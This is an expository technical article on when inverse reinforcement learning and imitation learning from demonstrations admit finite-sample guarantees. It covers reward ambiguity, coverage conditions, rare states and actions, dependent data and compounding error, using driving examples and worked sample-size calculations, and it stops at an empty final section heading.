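# Finite-sample guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrations can come from anywhere

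## What a finite-sample guarantee claims

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical account of what someone wants, from how that person behaves. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could work out the cost function behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from people's choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal and derived three algorithms for picking one.

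The practical motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that rewards are hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, distance from the car in front, the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive but could not confidently put weights on these things. Showing someone how to drive is easier. The person or system that gives the demonstration is called the demonstrator, or expert.

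A finite-sample guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning specifies a number n such that n demonstrations give error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. We can compute n before collecting any data. Whether such an n exists depends on how we define error and on where the demonstrations may come from.

### A road with two lanes

The usual model of behaviour over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or to each state-action pair. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

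Suppose a car starts in the left lane of a two-lane road. The state is "left" or "right", the actions are "keep" and "switch", and switching always works. The driver wants to be on the right, so each step there earns a reward of 1 and each step on the left earns 0. The obvious policy is to switch at once and then keep. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, this policy has value 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

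Occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) defines it for each pair of state and action, as (1 − γ) times the discounted sum, over steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability of being in that state and taking that action. The driver above has occupancy 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward, adding the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives the driver's value of 9 again. A policy's value under any reward can be computed from its occupancy in the same way.

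Real roads have too many states to list, so Abbeel and Ng describe each state by k features, numbers between 0 and 1 such as "has just collided" or "is in the middle lane". They take the reward to be a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. For any given weights, a policy's value depends only on its expected discounted feature totals, which they call its feature expectations.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

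An observer who watches the driver switch to the right and stay there cannot tell which reward lies behind it. A reward of zero everywhere fits, because then every policy is optimal. So does any reward that pays more on the right than on the left. Less obviously, both of these fit:

| State and action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| left, keep | 0 | 1 |
| left, switch | 0 | 10 |
| right, keep | 1 | 1 |
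| right, switch | 1 | −8 |

Reward A is the original. Reward B looks like the reward of a driver who loves leaving the left lane, but it comes from A by potential shaping. This method assigns any number η to each state and adds η(current state) − γ η(next state) to each reward. Here η is 10 on the left and 0 on the right. Over a whole drive, the discounted additions cancel except for the η of the starting state, so every policy that starts on the left gains exactly 10 and the ranking of these policies cannot change.

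The ranking can change when the road changes. Suppose roadworks swap the two actions in the left lane, so that a driver who keeps going merges right and one who tries to switch stays on the left. A planner with reward A keeps going and earns 9. A planner with reward B tries to switch forever, which earns 10 a step under B and nothing under A. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this for a broad class of regularised problems with safety constraints. They show that a recovered reward carries over to all nearby transition laws and all constraint levels only if it equals the true reward up to a constant.

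Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward the policy leaves undetermined. Their demonstrator randomises, choosing better actions more often, so its policy is more informative than the driver's "always switch". With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k entries. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) numbers and leaves n free. On the two-lane road, the reward has four unknowns and the policy gives two numbers, which leaves two that nobody can determine.

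This count already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy, as if from infinite data, so more drives on the same road do not reduce it. But other information can, and Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. A convention can also remove the n spare numbers, for example by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for rewards normalised in this way and in more general ways.

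### What counts as error

Because of this ambiguity, IRL research has at least three goals, and a sample size that is enough for one need not be enough for another.

The reward itself can be recovered only if a normalisation or some other source of information removes the spare degrees of freedom. The error is then a distance between the estimated and the true reward.

Another goal is to recover every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the feasible reward set. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. Ambiguity is not an error here because the goal is the whole set, but choosing a single reward remains a later step.

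The most modest goal is to learn a policy that performs well. The error is how far the policy's value falls short of the demonstrator's under the true reward, which the learner never sees. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never find the expert's reward, but that its policy still performs nearly as well as the expert.

A good estimate of the reward set is enough for planning. Metelli and colleagues show that estimating the set to accuracy ε gives an error proportional to Hε in the value of policies planned from it, where H is the number of steps in the task. The converse does not hold, because the same observations can be enough to act well but not to recover the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning what they like, assuming only that the learner's average loss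 relative to the best fixed action tends to zero. In the single-state case, the observer can copy the learner's last action and incur a total loss at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's own loss. But for any method of estimating the reward, there is such a learner for whom the accumulated estimation error grows in proportion to time.

### The statement in full

With an error measure chosen, the guarantee reads as follows. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1 there is a number n(ε, δ) such that, for every data source P in a stated class and every n ≥ n(ε, δ),

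Pr[ error after n demonstrations from P ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example. The learner sees one good answer to each of a set of questions and must then answer new ones. The guarantee has to hold for any distribution of questions, any demonstrator and any reward from a known class. The error is how far the learner's value falls below the demonstrator's.

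The quantifier over n comes before the one over the source P, so n may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on which member of the class is the true source. If the order were reversed, the statement would be much weaker, because every source would have some sufficient n but nobody would know which. Cao and colleagues use a result of this weaker kind when they estimate a policy by counting how often each action occurs in each state. The estimate converges if every state keeps recurring, but the result gives no sample size because a state may be arbitrarily rare.

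The probability is over the random draw of the data, which can produce an unrepresentative batch. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 therefore does not mean that the inferred reward has a 95% chance of being right. That claim would require a prior distribution over rewards.

### Ten averages and 1,199 drives

A small calculation shows where the distribution enters. Suppose ten features describe a drive, and for each drive the analyst records each feature's discounted average, a number in [0, 1]. The analyst wants to estimate all ten expected averages to within 0.05, with 95% confidence.

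Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the mean of n independent quantities in [0, 1] strays from its expectation. For one feature, the chance of missing by 0.05 or more is at most 2 exp(−2n × 0.05²). The chance that at least one of ten features misses is at most the sum of the ten chances (the union bound), hence at most 20 exp(−0.005n). Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln(400) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,198.3,

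so 1,199 drives suffice. Accuracy is the expensive part. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 raises the figure to 4,794, while going from ten features to a thousand raises it only to 2,120.

A learner needs only the ten averages to act well. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If every average is off by at most 0.05, the demonstrator's estimated value, on the same per-step scale, is also off by at most 0.05, whatever the weights are. A learner who finds a policy with exactly the estimated averages is therefore within 0.05 of the demonstrator, even without knowing the weights. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee relies on this kind of matching, as does much of Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, where the learner prepares for the worst possible weights. Both sample bounds contain ln(2k/δ), where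 k is the number of features.

The figure of 1,199 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the drives are independent draws. Each drive counts as one sample, however long the recording, because moments within a drive depend heavily on each other. If a fleet manager supplies 1,199 recordings of the same commute on the same morning, the effective sample size may be close to one.

The other assumption is that all drives come from one fixed source, and that the result will be used on that same source. Hoeffding's inequality does not require identical distributions. If the drives are independent but come from a changing mixture of roads, it still bounds the distance between the sample average and the average expectation over those roads. But this bound does not carry over to the road where somebody will use the result, because the expectation there may differ from the average.

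The bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The averages may cluster at 0 and 1 or fall anywhere between. Statisticians often call such a bound "distribution-free", but it still assumes independence and a fixed source.

### Three meanings of "no distributional assumption"

In work on learning from demonstrations the phrase can mean any of three things.

**An arbitrary demonstrator** may choose among actions in any way, but the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Traffic situations, for instance, arrive at random from the same city, and one driver overtakes where another hangs back. The calculation above already allows any fixed style of driving. Joshi and colleagues also allow demonstrators who adapt as they go. They make no assumption about style partly because a class of reward functions can be much smaller than a class of demonstrators. If each of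 ten questions has three correct answers, a single reward function describes what is correct, but there are 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) possible demonstrators even if we count only those who pick evenly from some subset of the correct answers to each question. The learner also only has to match the demonstrator's value, so a poor demonstrator is easier to match. A sample bound is available under this meaning, provided that the class of possible rewards is limited.

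Under **arbitrary coverage**, demonstrations come from a fixed distribution that may differ in any way from the one met in use. For example, all the recorded drives might be on dry motorways by day, while the car will be used on mountain roads in winter. Even if the drives are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives accurate averages only for dry motorways. Most published guarantees exclude this case by an explicit condition. Metelli and colleagues let the learner choose the coverage by querying the expert in any state. They note that their worst-case error measure becomes untenable when the data consist only of trajectories, because some states may be almost unreachable. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) reports that earlier work with fixed datasets instead requires the expert's occupancy of every reachable state-action pair to be at least some d_min, with the number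 of episodes growing as 1/d_min. Under arbitrary coverage d_min may be zero, and simple counterexamples show that without some such condition, no finite n makes the (ε, δ) statement true for every source.

**Arbitrary sequence.** Situations may arrive in any order and may depend on one another and on the learner's behavior, as when a driving instructor picks tomorrow's route after seeing today's mistakes. The film viewer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues is a milder departure from independent draws. The viewer tries one genre after another before settling on thrillers, while a recommendation system tries to learn from both the early and late choices. These choices follow a rule that improves with time, whereas an arbitrary sequence need not follow any rule. There is then no population from which the next case is drawn, so "expected error on a new situation" has no meaning and the (ε, δ) statement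 cannot be formulated as it stands. Guarantees for arbitrary sequences have to use a quantity that is defined for every sequence, such as the number of mistakes or the total value lost.

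## Testing whether the demonstrations can support any sample bound

Without any assumption about coverage, a situation that distinguishes two rewards can be arbitrarily rare in the data, which rules out a sample bound. A short counterexample shows this, and readers can use it to test any claimed guarantee.

### One fallen tree and two rewards

Suppose a fallen tree sometimes blocks a road, and the driver can brake or swerve. Reward A gives 1 for braking at the tree and 0 for swerving, and reward B does the reverse. The two rewards are identical in every other state, and braking and swerving lead to the same next state. A driver who acts optimally at the tree gets 1 there under either reward, so the best choices elsewhere, such as whether to take this road, are the same under A and B.

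A driver with reward A brakes for the tree, and one with reward B swerves. Suppose the n demonstrations are independent and each includes the tree with probability p. The chance that none includes it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 90% when n = 1,000 and p = 0.0001. When none includes the tree, the demonstrations look identical whichever reward the driver has.

The learner still has to choose an action at the tree. When the data contain no tree, any learning method, randomised or not, brakes with the same probability under A as under B. Braking is wrong under B and swerving is wrong under A, so the two error probabilities add up to 1 and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For at least one of the two rewards, therefore,

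Pr[ wrong action at the tree ] ≥ ½ (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the figures above, the learner errs at least 45% of the time. A learner that estimates the reward itself does no better, because A and B differ by 1 in two entries, so no estimate can be closer than 1/2 to both.

Bringing the right-hand side down to 5% takes 23,025 demonstrations when p = 0.0001 and about 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. No n fixed in advance works for every p, because if p = 1/(10n), then (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.9 and the error probability is at least 45%.

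Restricting the class of rewards does not help if it still contains two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one state and different behaviour in another. Arbitrary coverage allows the first state to have probability 1 − p and the second p. Rewards that are weighted sums of a few features also contain such pairs. For example, two drivers who differ only in the weight they put on pedestrians drive alike on a motorway but may drive differently on a street with pedestrians.

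No finite n makes a published (ε, δ) guarantee true for every source in its stated class if three conditions hold. First, the class allows some situation to be arbitrarily rare. Second, two permitted rewards produce different demonstrations in that situation and the same demonstrations everywhere else. Third, the error measure assigns the resulting mistake a value greater than ε, however small the situation's probability p is. If any condition fails, this argument does not apply, although a bound may still be impossible for another reason.

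The test does not rule out the earlier figure of 1,199 drives. Suppose one of the ten features is "has just collided" and one drive in 10,000 contains a collision. The sample then has an 89% chance of containing no collisions, in which case the analyst estimates the average of this feature as 0. The true average is at most 0.0001, so the error is far inside the tolerance of 0.05. A rare event adds to the error only in proportion to its frequency, so the last part of the test is not met.

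### No rate and no convergence

For any fixed p above 0, the tree turns up sooner or later, and a learner who copies what the driver did there makes no further mistake. The following two statements differ only in the order of their quantifiers, but the first is true and the second false:

- For every p > 0 there is an n such that n demonstrations include the tree with probability at least 95%.
- There is an n such that, for every p > 0, n demonstrations include the tree with probability at least 95%.

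A finite-sample guarantee needs the second, while the first promises only eventual success.

After 1,000 independent drives without a fallen tree, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that p, the share of drives that include one, is below 0.3%. No number of such drives can show that p is above zero, because the record would be the same if trees never fell.

With one rare state, the chance of failure falls exponentially as demonstrations are added, although at an unknown rate. With infinitely many states, even exponential decline isn't guaranteed. For example, if the probability of the i-th state is proportional to 1/i^1.1, the total probability of the states that n demonstrations have missed shrinks roughly as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Replacing 1.1 with an exponent closer to 1 makes the decline even slower.

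When p is exactly 0, more data do not help, because a learner who sees only treeless roads cannot distinguish A from B. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this case for a learner who receives fixed recordings and cannot ask for more. The recordings come from the expert and from a second "behavioural" policy, which may explore more widely. If the behavioural policy never tries some action in some state, the learner never finds out where that action leads, even from infinitely many recordings. Whether a reward makes the expert optimal can depend on where that action leads. The paper proves that the feasible reward set is not learnable under such partial coverage.

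Lazzati and colleagues respond by redefining the feasible set. Earlier definitions required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Theirs requires it to be optimal only from the starting states, so the expert's behavior in states it never reaches no longer matters. Where untried actions lead is still unknown, so they estimate two sets that bracket the feasible set. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the expert under every transition law consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. They prove that no learnable sets bracket the feasible set more tightly.

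In one example, no recorded driver takes a certain turning. A reward function that assigns a higher value to some unvisited village than to the main road fits the recordings if the turning does not lead to the village and conflicts with them if it does, so it belongs only to the outer set. A reward function that assigns its maximum value to every step of the recorded route belongs to both sets, because no turning could lead to a higher reward.

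The new target copes with p = 0, but small positive probabilities still matter. Given a separate behavioural data set, the number of expert recordings that is enough for Lazzati and colleagues' first algorithm does not depend on ε. Up to logarithmic factors it is

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − d_min)),

where d_min is again the expert's smallest non-zero occupancy, here measured at each step separately. This is (1 − p)ⁿ = δ solved for n. Their expert is deterministic, so a single sighting settles what it does in a state, and the recordings only have to include every state it visits. Nobody can compute this number without a lower limit on d_min.

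Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a proof that learning from only a few representative expert trajectories can, with high probability, produce a policy far worse than the best one under the expert's reward. They train a policy to keep its worst shortfall small across a set of rewards that fit the demonstrations well. At the fallen tree, such a learner would toss a coin between braking and swerving and lose 1/2 on average under either reward. This is better than risking a loss of 1 by always choosing the same action, but no policy can guarantee an average loss below 1/2 under both rewards.

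### When use matches the demonstrations

Now suppose that the car meets a fallen tree with the same probability p as the recorded drivers did. For simplicity, let each demonstration and each use consist of one situation and one action, and let L be the largest possible loss from a wrong action. The average loss from the tree is at most pL. When p is large, the mistake can add a lot to the average loss, but it is unlikely because the data almost certainly include the tree. When p is small, the mistake is likely but adds little to the average loss.

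These two effects offset each other enough to give a sample bound. The average loss can exceed ε only if p is greater than ε/L, and in that case the chance of missing the tree in n demonstrations is below (1 − ε/L)ⁿ. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 299 demonstrations are enough. This number holds for every p, including 0, so the bound doesn't require knowing how often trees fall.

The same 299 demonstrations are of little use if an inspector tests the car on a course where half the runs include a tree. The average loss can then reach L/2, and the chance that the data include no tree is as high as before. The rare state does harm because it occurs more often in use than in the data, and coverage conditions limit how much more often that can be.

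The matched guarantee requires L to be finite and known. If rewards were unbounded, a loss of 1/p² at the tree would make even a matched average as large as 1/p. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise bound their class of rewards before they derive a sample size. The guarantee also weakens as the number of states grows. If each of S states needs its own demonstration, the expected loss from all the unseen ones is at most SL/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. With 10,000 demonstrations, this bound is 0.0037L for 100 states, but for a million states it exceeds L and is useless. In tasks that last several steps, the guarantee also requires that the learner's own actions not change which states arise.

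Published rates for matched use are much better than the counterexample suggests. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a form of IRL that rewards randomness in the policy, the excess Kullback–Leibler risk over whole trajectories falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert demonstrations. This risk measures how well the learned policy predicts the expert's trajectories, averaged over those trajectories, so situations the expert rarely meets have little weight.

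### A thousand copies of one drive

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ multiplies n chances of missing the tree, which is valid only if the demonstrations are independent. Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 files that are all copies of the same drive, and that one drive in a hundred includes a tree. Each file on its own has the right distribution, since it shows a tree with probability 0.01. But the chance that no file shows a tree is 99%, the same as for a single drive. For 1,000 independent drives, it would be about 0.004%.

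Using the learner on the same roads the data came from gives no protection here. If half of all drives include a tree, the thousand copies of one drive all lack a tree with probability 1/2, and the learner may then lose L/2 on average on those roads.

Partial repetition has a milder effect of the same kind. Let each recording repeat the previous one with probability r and otherwise show a fresh drive. The chance that no recording includes the tree is

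(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − r)p)ⁿ⁻¹.

When r = 0.99 and p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 recordings all miss the tree, because on average they contain only about 11 different drives. For a known r below 1, this formula gives the number of recordings needed to see the tree. If r may be anything below 1, then, as before, no single n is enough for every r, because for every n some r makes the recordings nearly all alike.

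A guarantee can therefore hold for dependent demonstrations as long as something limits the dependence. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models the demonstrations as a Markov chain, in which each observation depends on the one before, and assumes an invariant distribution, one that stays the same from step to step. It obtains finite-sample guarantees for both the expert's policy and a canonical choice of reward. The sample size also has to depend on how quickly the influence of earlier observations fades, because the repeating recordings have the same invariant distribution for every r below 1 but differ enormously in how much information they contain. An arbitrary sequence has no such limit on dependence, so no number of recordings guarantees more information than one drive contains.

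### Actions the expert hardly ever takes

Rare actions can cause the same trouble as rare states. Metelli and colleagues let the learner query the expert in any state, which removes the problem of state coverage. But an optimal expert may still randomise among equally good actions in any proportions, and so may take some of them very rarely.

The feasible reward set depends on which actions the expert ever takes, not on how often it takes them, because every action with positive probability has to be optimal. If the expert is deterministic, one query per state and step reveals all of these actions, so S × H queries are enough for S states and H steps. If the expert randomises, the problem is harder, because an action that has not yet appeared may be one the expert never takes or one it takes once in a million times.

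To measure the difficulty, Metelli and colleagues build a family of problems in which the expert takes the same action, a₀, almost everywhere. In one state at one step, the expert may instead take a second action, a\*, with a small probability π_min. If the expert never takes a\*, a reward of 1 for a₀ and −1 for a\* is feasible. If the expert sometimes takes a\*, the two actions must have the same reward, because both lead to the same place. The closest reward to the first that meets this condition gives 0 to both actions, at a distance of 1. The two feasible sets are therefore at least 1 apart, and no estimate can be closer than 1/2 to both.

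From this they derive a lower bound on the expected number of queries. For ε up to 1/2, and an expert whose policy may change from step to step, it is

S H ln(1/δ) / (8 ln(1/(1 − π_min))).

With 100 states, 10 steps, δ = 0.05 and π_min = 0.001, the learner needs at least 374,000 queries, compared with 1,000 for a deterministic expert. The tolerance ε does not appear in the formula, so accepting a larger error within this range does not lower the bound. As π_min approaches 0, the bound goes to infinity, and Metelli and colleagues conclude that the problem becomes non-learnable.

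A learner can decide when to stop if it knows π_min, the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action it uses. If π_min is at least 0.001, an action the expert uses has less than a 5% chance of never appearing in 2,995 answers. An algorithm that uses this test, with a stricter threshold to cover all states and actions at once, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If the learner knows only that π_min is positive, it can't justify stopping after any number of answers.

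Thus no sample bound for the feasible set can hold for an arbitrary demonstrator, even when every demonstrated action is optimal. It is still possible to bound the value lost relative to the demonstrator, as Joshi and colleagues do. In the hard example above, a learner who has never seen a\* can take a₀ and lose nothing. The missing information would matter if somebody used the reward where a₀ is no longer available.

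*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) shows that the number of recordings needed depends on how error is measured. The learner has a fixed set of recordings with the expert's action marked at each step, and the guarantee covers the states that a chosen evaluation policy visits. Under a coverage condition, the required number of recordings includes a term proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert takes any action. If the evaluation policy is the expert's own and the rewards are bounded, the theorem needs no assumption on Δ and the term disappears, because actions the expert almost never takes then contribute almost nothing to the error.

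The 1/Δ term also disappears if somebody labels each recorded action yes or no, according to whether the expert would ever take it, instead of marking what the expert did. Without that label, finding this out might take thousands of observations.

### More states than anyone can ask about

Learning the feasible set is impractical in large state spaces, even when the expert is deterministic and answers queries about any state. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proves that the number of expert samples must grow at least in proportion to the number of states in linear Markov decision processes, where both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this structure can make the sample size depend on d instead of the number of states.

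A single answer can rule out almost every reward that fits all the others. The paper illustrates this with two states, but it can also happen with a thousand. Consider a one-step task with a single feature, equal to 1 for braking and 0 for swerving in every state. The reward is θ times that feature, with θ between −1 and 1. If the expert brakes in all 1,000 states, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert instead swerves in one state, the swerve requires θ ≤ 0 while the other 999 states require θ ≥ 0, so only the zero reward is left. A learner who has queried a random half of the states has a 50% chance of having missed the state where the expert swerves.

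Drawing the demonstrations from the same distribution of states where the learner will be used does not help with estimating the feasible set. The one odd state is enough to rule out a reward of 1 for braking in all the others, so the error in the estimated set stays large even if the expert almost never visits that state. However, a learner who brakes everywhere makes a mistake only in that state, and loses at most that state's probability times L.

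"Infeasible" therefore has a narrower meaning here than under arbitrary coverage. Any finite state space has a sufficient sample size, because the learner can query every state at every step. But that sample size grows with the number of states, so no single n is enough for state spaces of every size.

The paper also considers two smoothness assumptions. The first, that nearby states have similar features, does not help, because the expert may still brake in one state and swerve in a neighbouring one. The second is that the features of the expert's actions differ between two states by at most K times the distance between them. If different actions in a state also always have clearly different features, one query reveals the expert's action throughout a neighbourhood.

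Suppose the states are positions along a one-kilometre road, with K = 10 per kilometre. If the features of different actions are always more than 0.5 apart, each query settles the positions within 25 metres on either side, so 20 queries cover the road. If the gap may be as small as 0.005, the same method takes 2,000 queries. If the gap has no known minimum, the number of queries has no upper bound, just as with π_min.

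In all these cases, the learner lacks the expert's policy. Given that policy and the set of states it visits, the paper's algorithm estimates the feasible set from a number of exploratory episodes that depends on d, H, ε and δ but not on the number of states. Without the policy, the paper estimates how compatible a given reward is with the demonstrations rather than classifying rewards as feasible or infeasible. Its algorithm for this task, CATY-IRL, also has a sample size independent of the number of states in linear Markov decision processes.

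## Finding out whose actions were carried out

The figure of 299 demonstrations for the fallen tree applied to tasks with a single action. In longer tasks, each action influences which states come next, so the executed policy, the rule whose actions are carried out, determines which states arise. A learner who studies a driver's recordings and then drives may soon reach states that the driver never encountered, even on the same roads.

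The standard proof of a sample bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to independent demonstrations and assumes that the states in the data match the states in use. If the expert drives while the data come in, the demonstrations can be independent, but the states match the expert's driving and not the learner's. If the learner drives, the states can match, but they depend on what the learner has already learned. Anyone who judges a guarantee therefore has to know who was driving. Four arrangements are common:

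| Arrangement | What determines the states | Are the data independent? |
|---|---|---|
| The expert acts alone | The expert's policy | Between drives, if each starts afresh, but not within a drive |
| The learner acts and the expert labels the states reached | The learner's current policy | Only between drives under the same version of the policy |
| The learner acts and the expert demonstrates after an error | The learner's policy, and which of its actions count as errors | No, because earlier demonstrations change the policy and its errors |
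| Both act together | The two policies jointly | No, because the learner adapts to earlier responses and the partner adapts to the learner |

When the environment follows fixed laws, all of this dependence comes from the learner's algorithm and the other person's responses. A proof can use that structure, which an arbitrary sequence lacks.

### Errors that compound

Imitation learning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward, is the simplest example of the mismatch. Suppose a learner picks a wrong action with probability 0.001 per step in the states the expert visits. Suppose also that a wrong action takes the car into states that no recording contains, where every later action is wrong. The expected number of wrong actions on a 100-step drive is then about 4.9, compared with 0.1 if the car always stayed in the expert's states. On a 200-step drive it is about 18.8, so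 doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound. If the learner's error rate is ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some problems the excess grows quadratically with T. They also trained a controller for a racing game on a human's laps. Adding more laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

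Inverse reinforcement learning partly solves this problem. A planner with the right reward and a model of where actions lead can work out how to return to the lane even if nobody has demonstrated it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) cites earlier results in which known transition laws, or practice in the environment, reduce the effect of a task's length. However, the recordings may not determine the reward away from the expert's route.

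Foster and colleagues also prove that plain copying can avoid quadratic growth. Their learner chooses, from a finite class Π of policies, the one that assigns the highest probability to the recorded actions. If the expert is deterministic and its policy belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's value falls short of the expert's by at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded drives and R is the largest possible total reward. For 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, a shortfall of at most 1% of R takes 8,478 drives, however long each drive is.

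The proof compares whole drives instead of single steps. The learner and the expert take the same actions until they first disagree, so the chance that a drive contains any disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. The proof can therefore use the expert's recordings to bound that chance. The learner loses nothing on a drive without a disagreement and at most R on a drive with one.

This guarantee holds even if the expert drives badly, but it doesn't cover every demonstrator, because the expert's policy must belong to the known class Π. If the policy can follow a separate rule at every step, ln|Π| grows with the length of the drive and the advantage shrinks. If the expert randomises, the shortfall generally decreases only as 1/√n.

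A learner almost never matches a steering angle exactly, so nearly every drive contains a disagreement and the argument gives no useful bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds on compounding error for tasks with continuous actions, even when the expert and the environment are deterministic and smooth. These bounds rely on the learner's uncertainty about the environment. If the learner knew the transition law and knew that the expert's driving was stable under it, it could avoid the problem by considering only stable policies. The paper also shows that expert data with sufficient coverage prevent errors from compounding.

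### Labels for the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects data in the states the learner itself reaches. In the first round, the expert drives and the algorithm trains a policy on the recordings. In each later round, the learner's current policy drives, the expert labels each state reached with the action it would have taken, and the algorithm retrains on all the data so far. In the racing game, with one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

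The labels in round ten depend on the policy from round nine, so they are not independent draws. Ross and colleagues handle this with online learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses a policy and observes its loss. Regret is the total loss of the chosen policies minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero even if an adversary picks the loss functions. The proof therefore allows each round's loss to depend on the learner, as it does when the loss is how much the current policy disagrees with the expert in the states that policy reaches.

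Let e be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight and g the average regret. If we measure each chosen policy's loss in the states that policy visits, the average loss is at most e + g, plus a small term for rounds in which the expert is in control. At least one of the chosen policies does no worse than this average. That policy performs well in the states its own actions lead to, which training on the expert's recordings alone could not ensure.

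A second step accounts for the small number of drives in each round. Given the earlier drives, the policy for the next drive is fixed, and the difference between its expected and measured loss is zero on average. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds how far it is likely to move from zero. With m drives in each of N rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the average difference exceeds √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) with probability at most δ.

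Bringing this down to 0.05 with δ = 0.05 takes 2,397 drives. Hoeffding's inequality would give 600 for independent drives. The number is larger because the proof lets each difference vary between −1 and 1, not because the drives are dependent. Given the past, each difference lies in an interval of length 1. A sharper version of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality uses this and gives 600 for the dependent drives too.

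The term e is harder to control. It measures how closely a single policy can match the expert's labels over all rounds, and its value is unknown until the labels arrive. DAgger's theorem gives a finite-sample bound on total error in advance only if another assumption limits e, for example that the class contains an accurate policy for every distribution of states.

DAgger also needs an expert who can label states that the expert would never have entered, and a loss that the learner can observe. The learner can observe when it disagrees with a label, but not its value under the true reward. To connect the two, Ross and colleagues let u be the most value that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. A policy with error rate ε in its own states then loses at most uTε relative to the expert. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, this bound is 0.2. If a single wrong action can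 ruin the rest of the drive, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

DAgger returns a policy, not a reward. Ross and colleagues suggest as future work that the learner inside the loop could infer a cost function for a planner. Labeling the learner's states also doesn't always reduce the amount of data needed. Foster and colleagues prove that when the policy uses the same rule at every step and the expert's policy is in the policy class, no method that queries the expert can improve on their rate for every policy class, even when u is 1. Queries can help when each step has its own rule.

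Questions to the expert can help far more when the expert makes random mistakes that the learner should not copy. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) compare the learner with a policy that always takes the noisy expert's most probable action. They construct a task of H steps in which any method that only receives recordings needs a number of drives proportional to 2ᴴ. Suppose a route has 20 turnings and the expert chooses correctly at each one three times in four. Only about 0.3% of the expert's drives follow the correct route to the end, so the later turnings hardly appear in the data. A learner who can ask at each turning does not have to wait for a perfect drive. This does not contradict Foster and colleagues, who compare the learner with the expert's actual driving, mistakes included.

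The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues queries the expert for a label only when its own prediction is uncertain. Its bounds on regret and on the number of queries hold even when an adversary changes the starting state and the transition law between episodes. But the bounds don't cover an arbitrary demonstrator, because the expert's noise must follow a model from a known class.

### Demonstrations that follow errors

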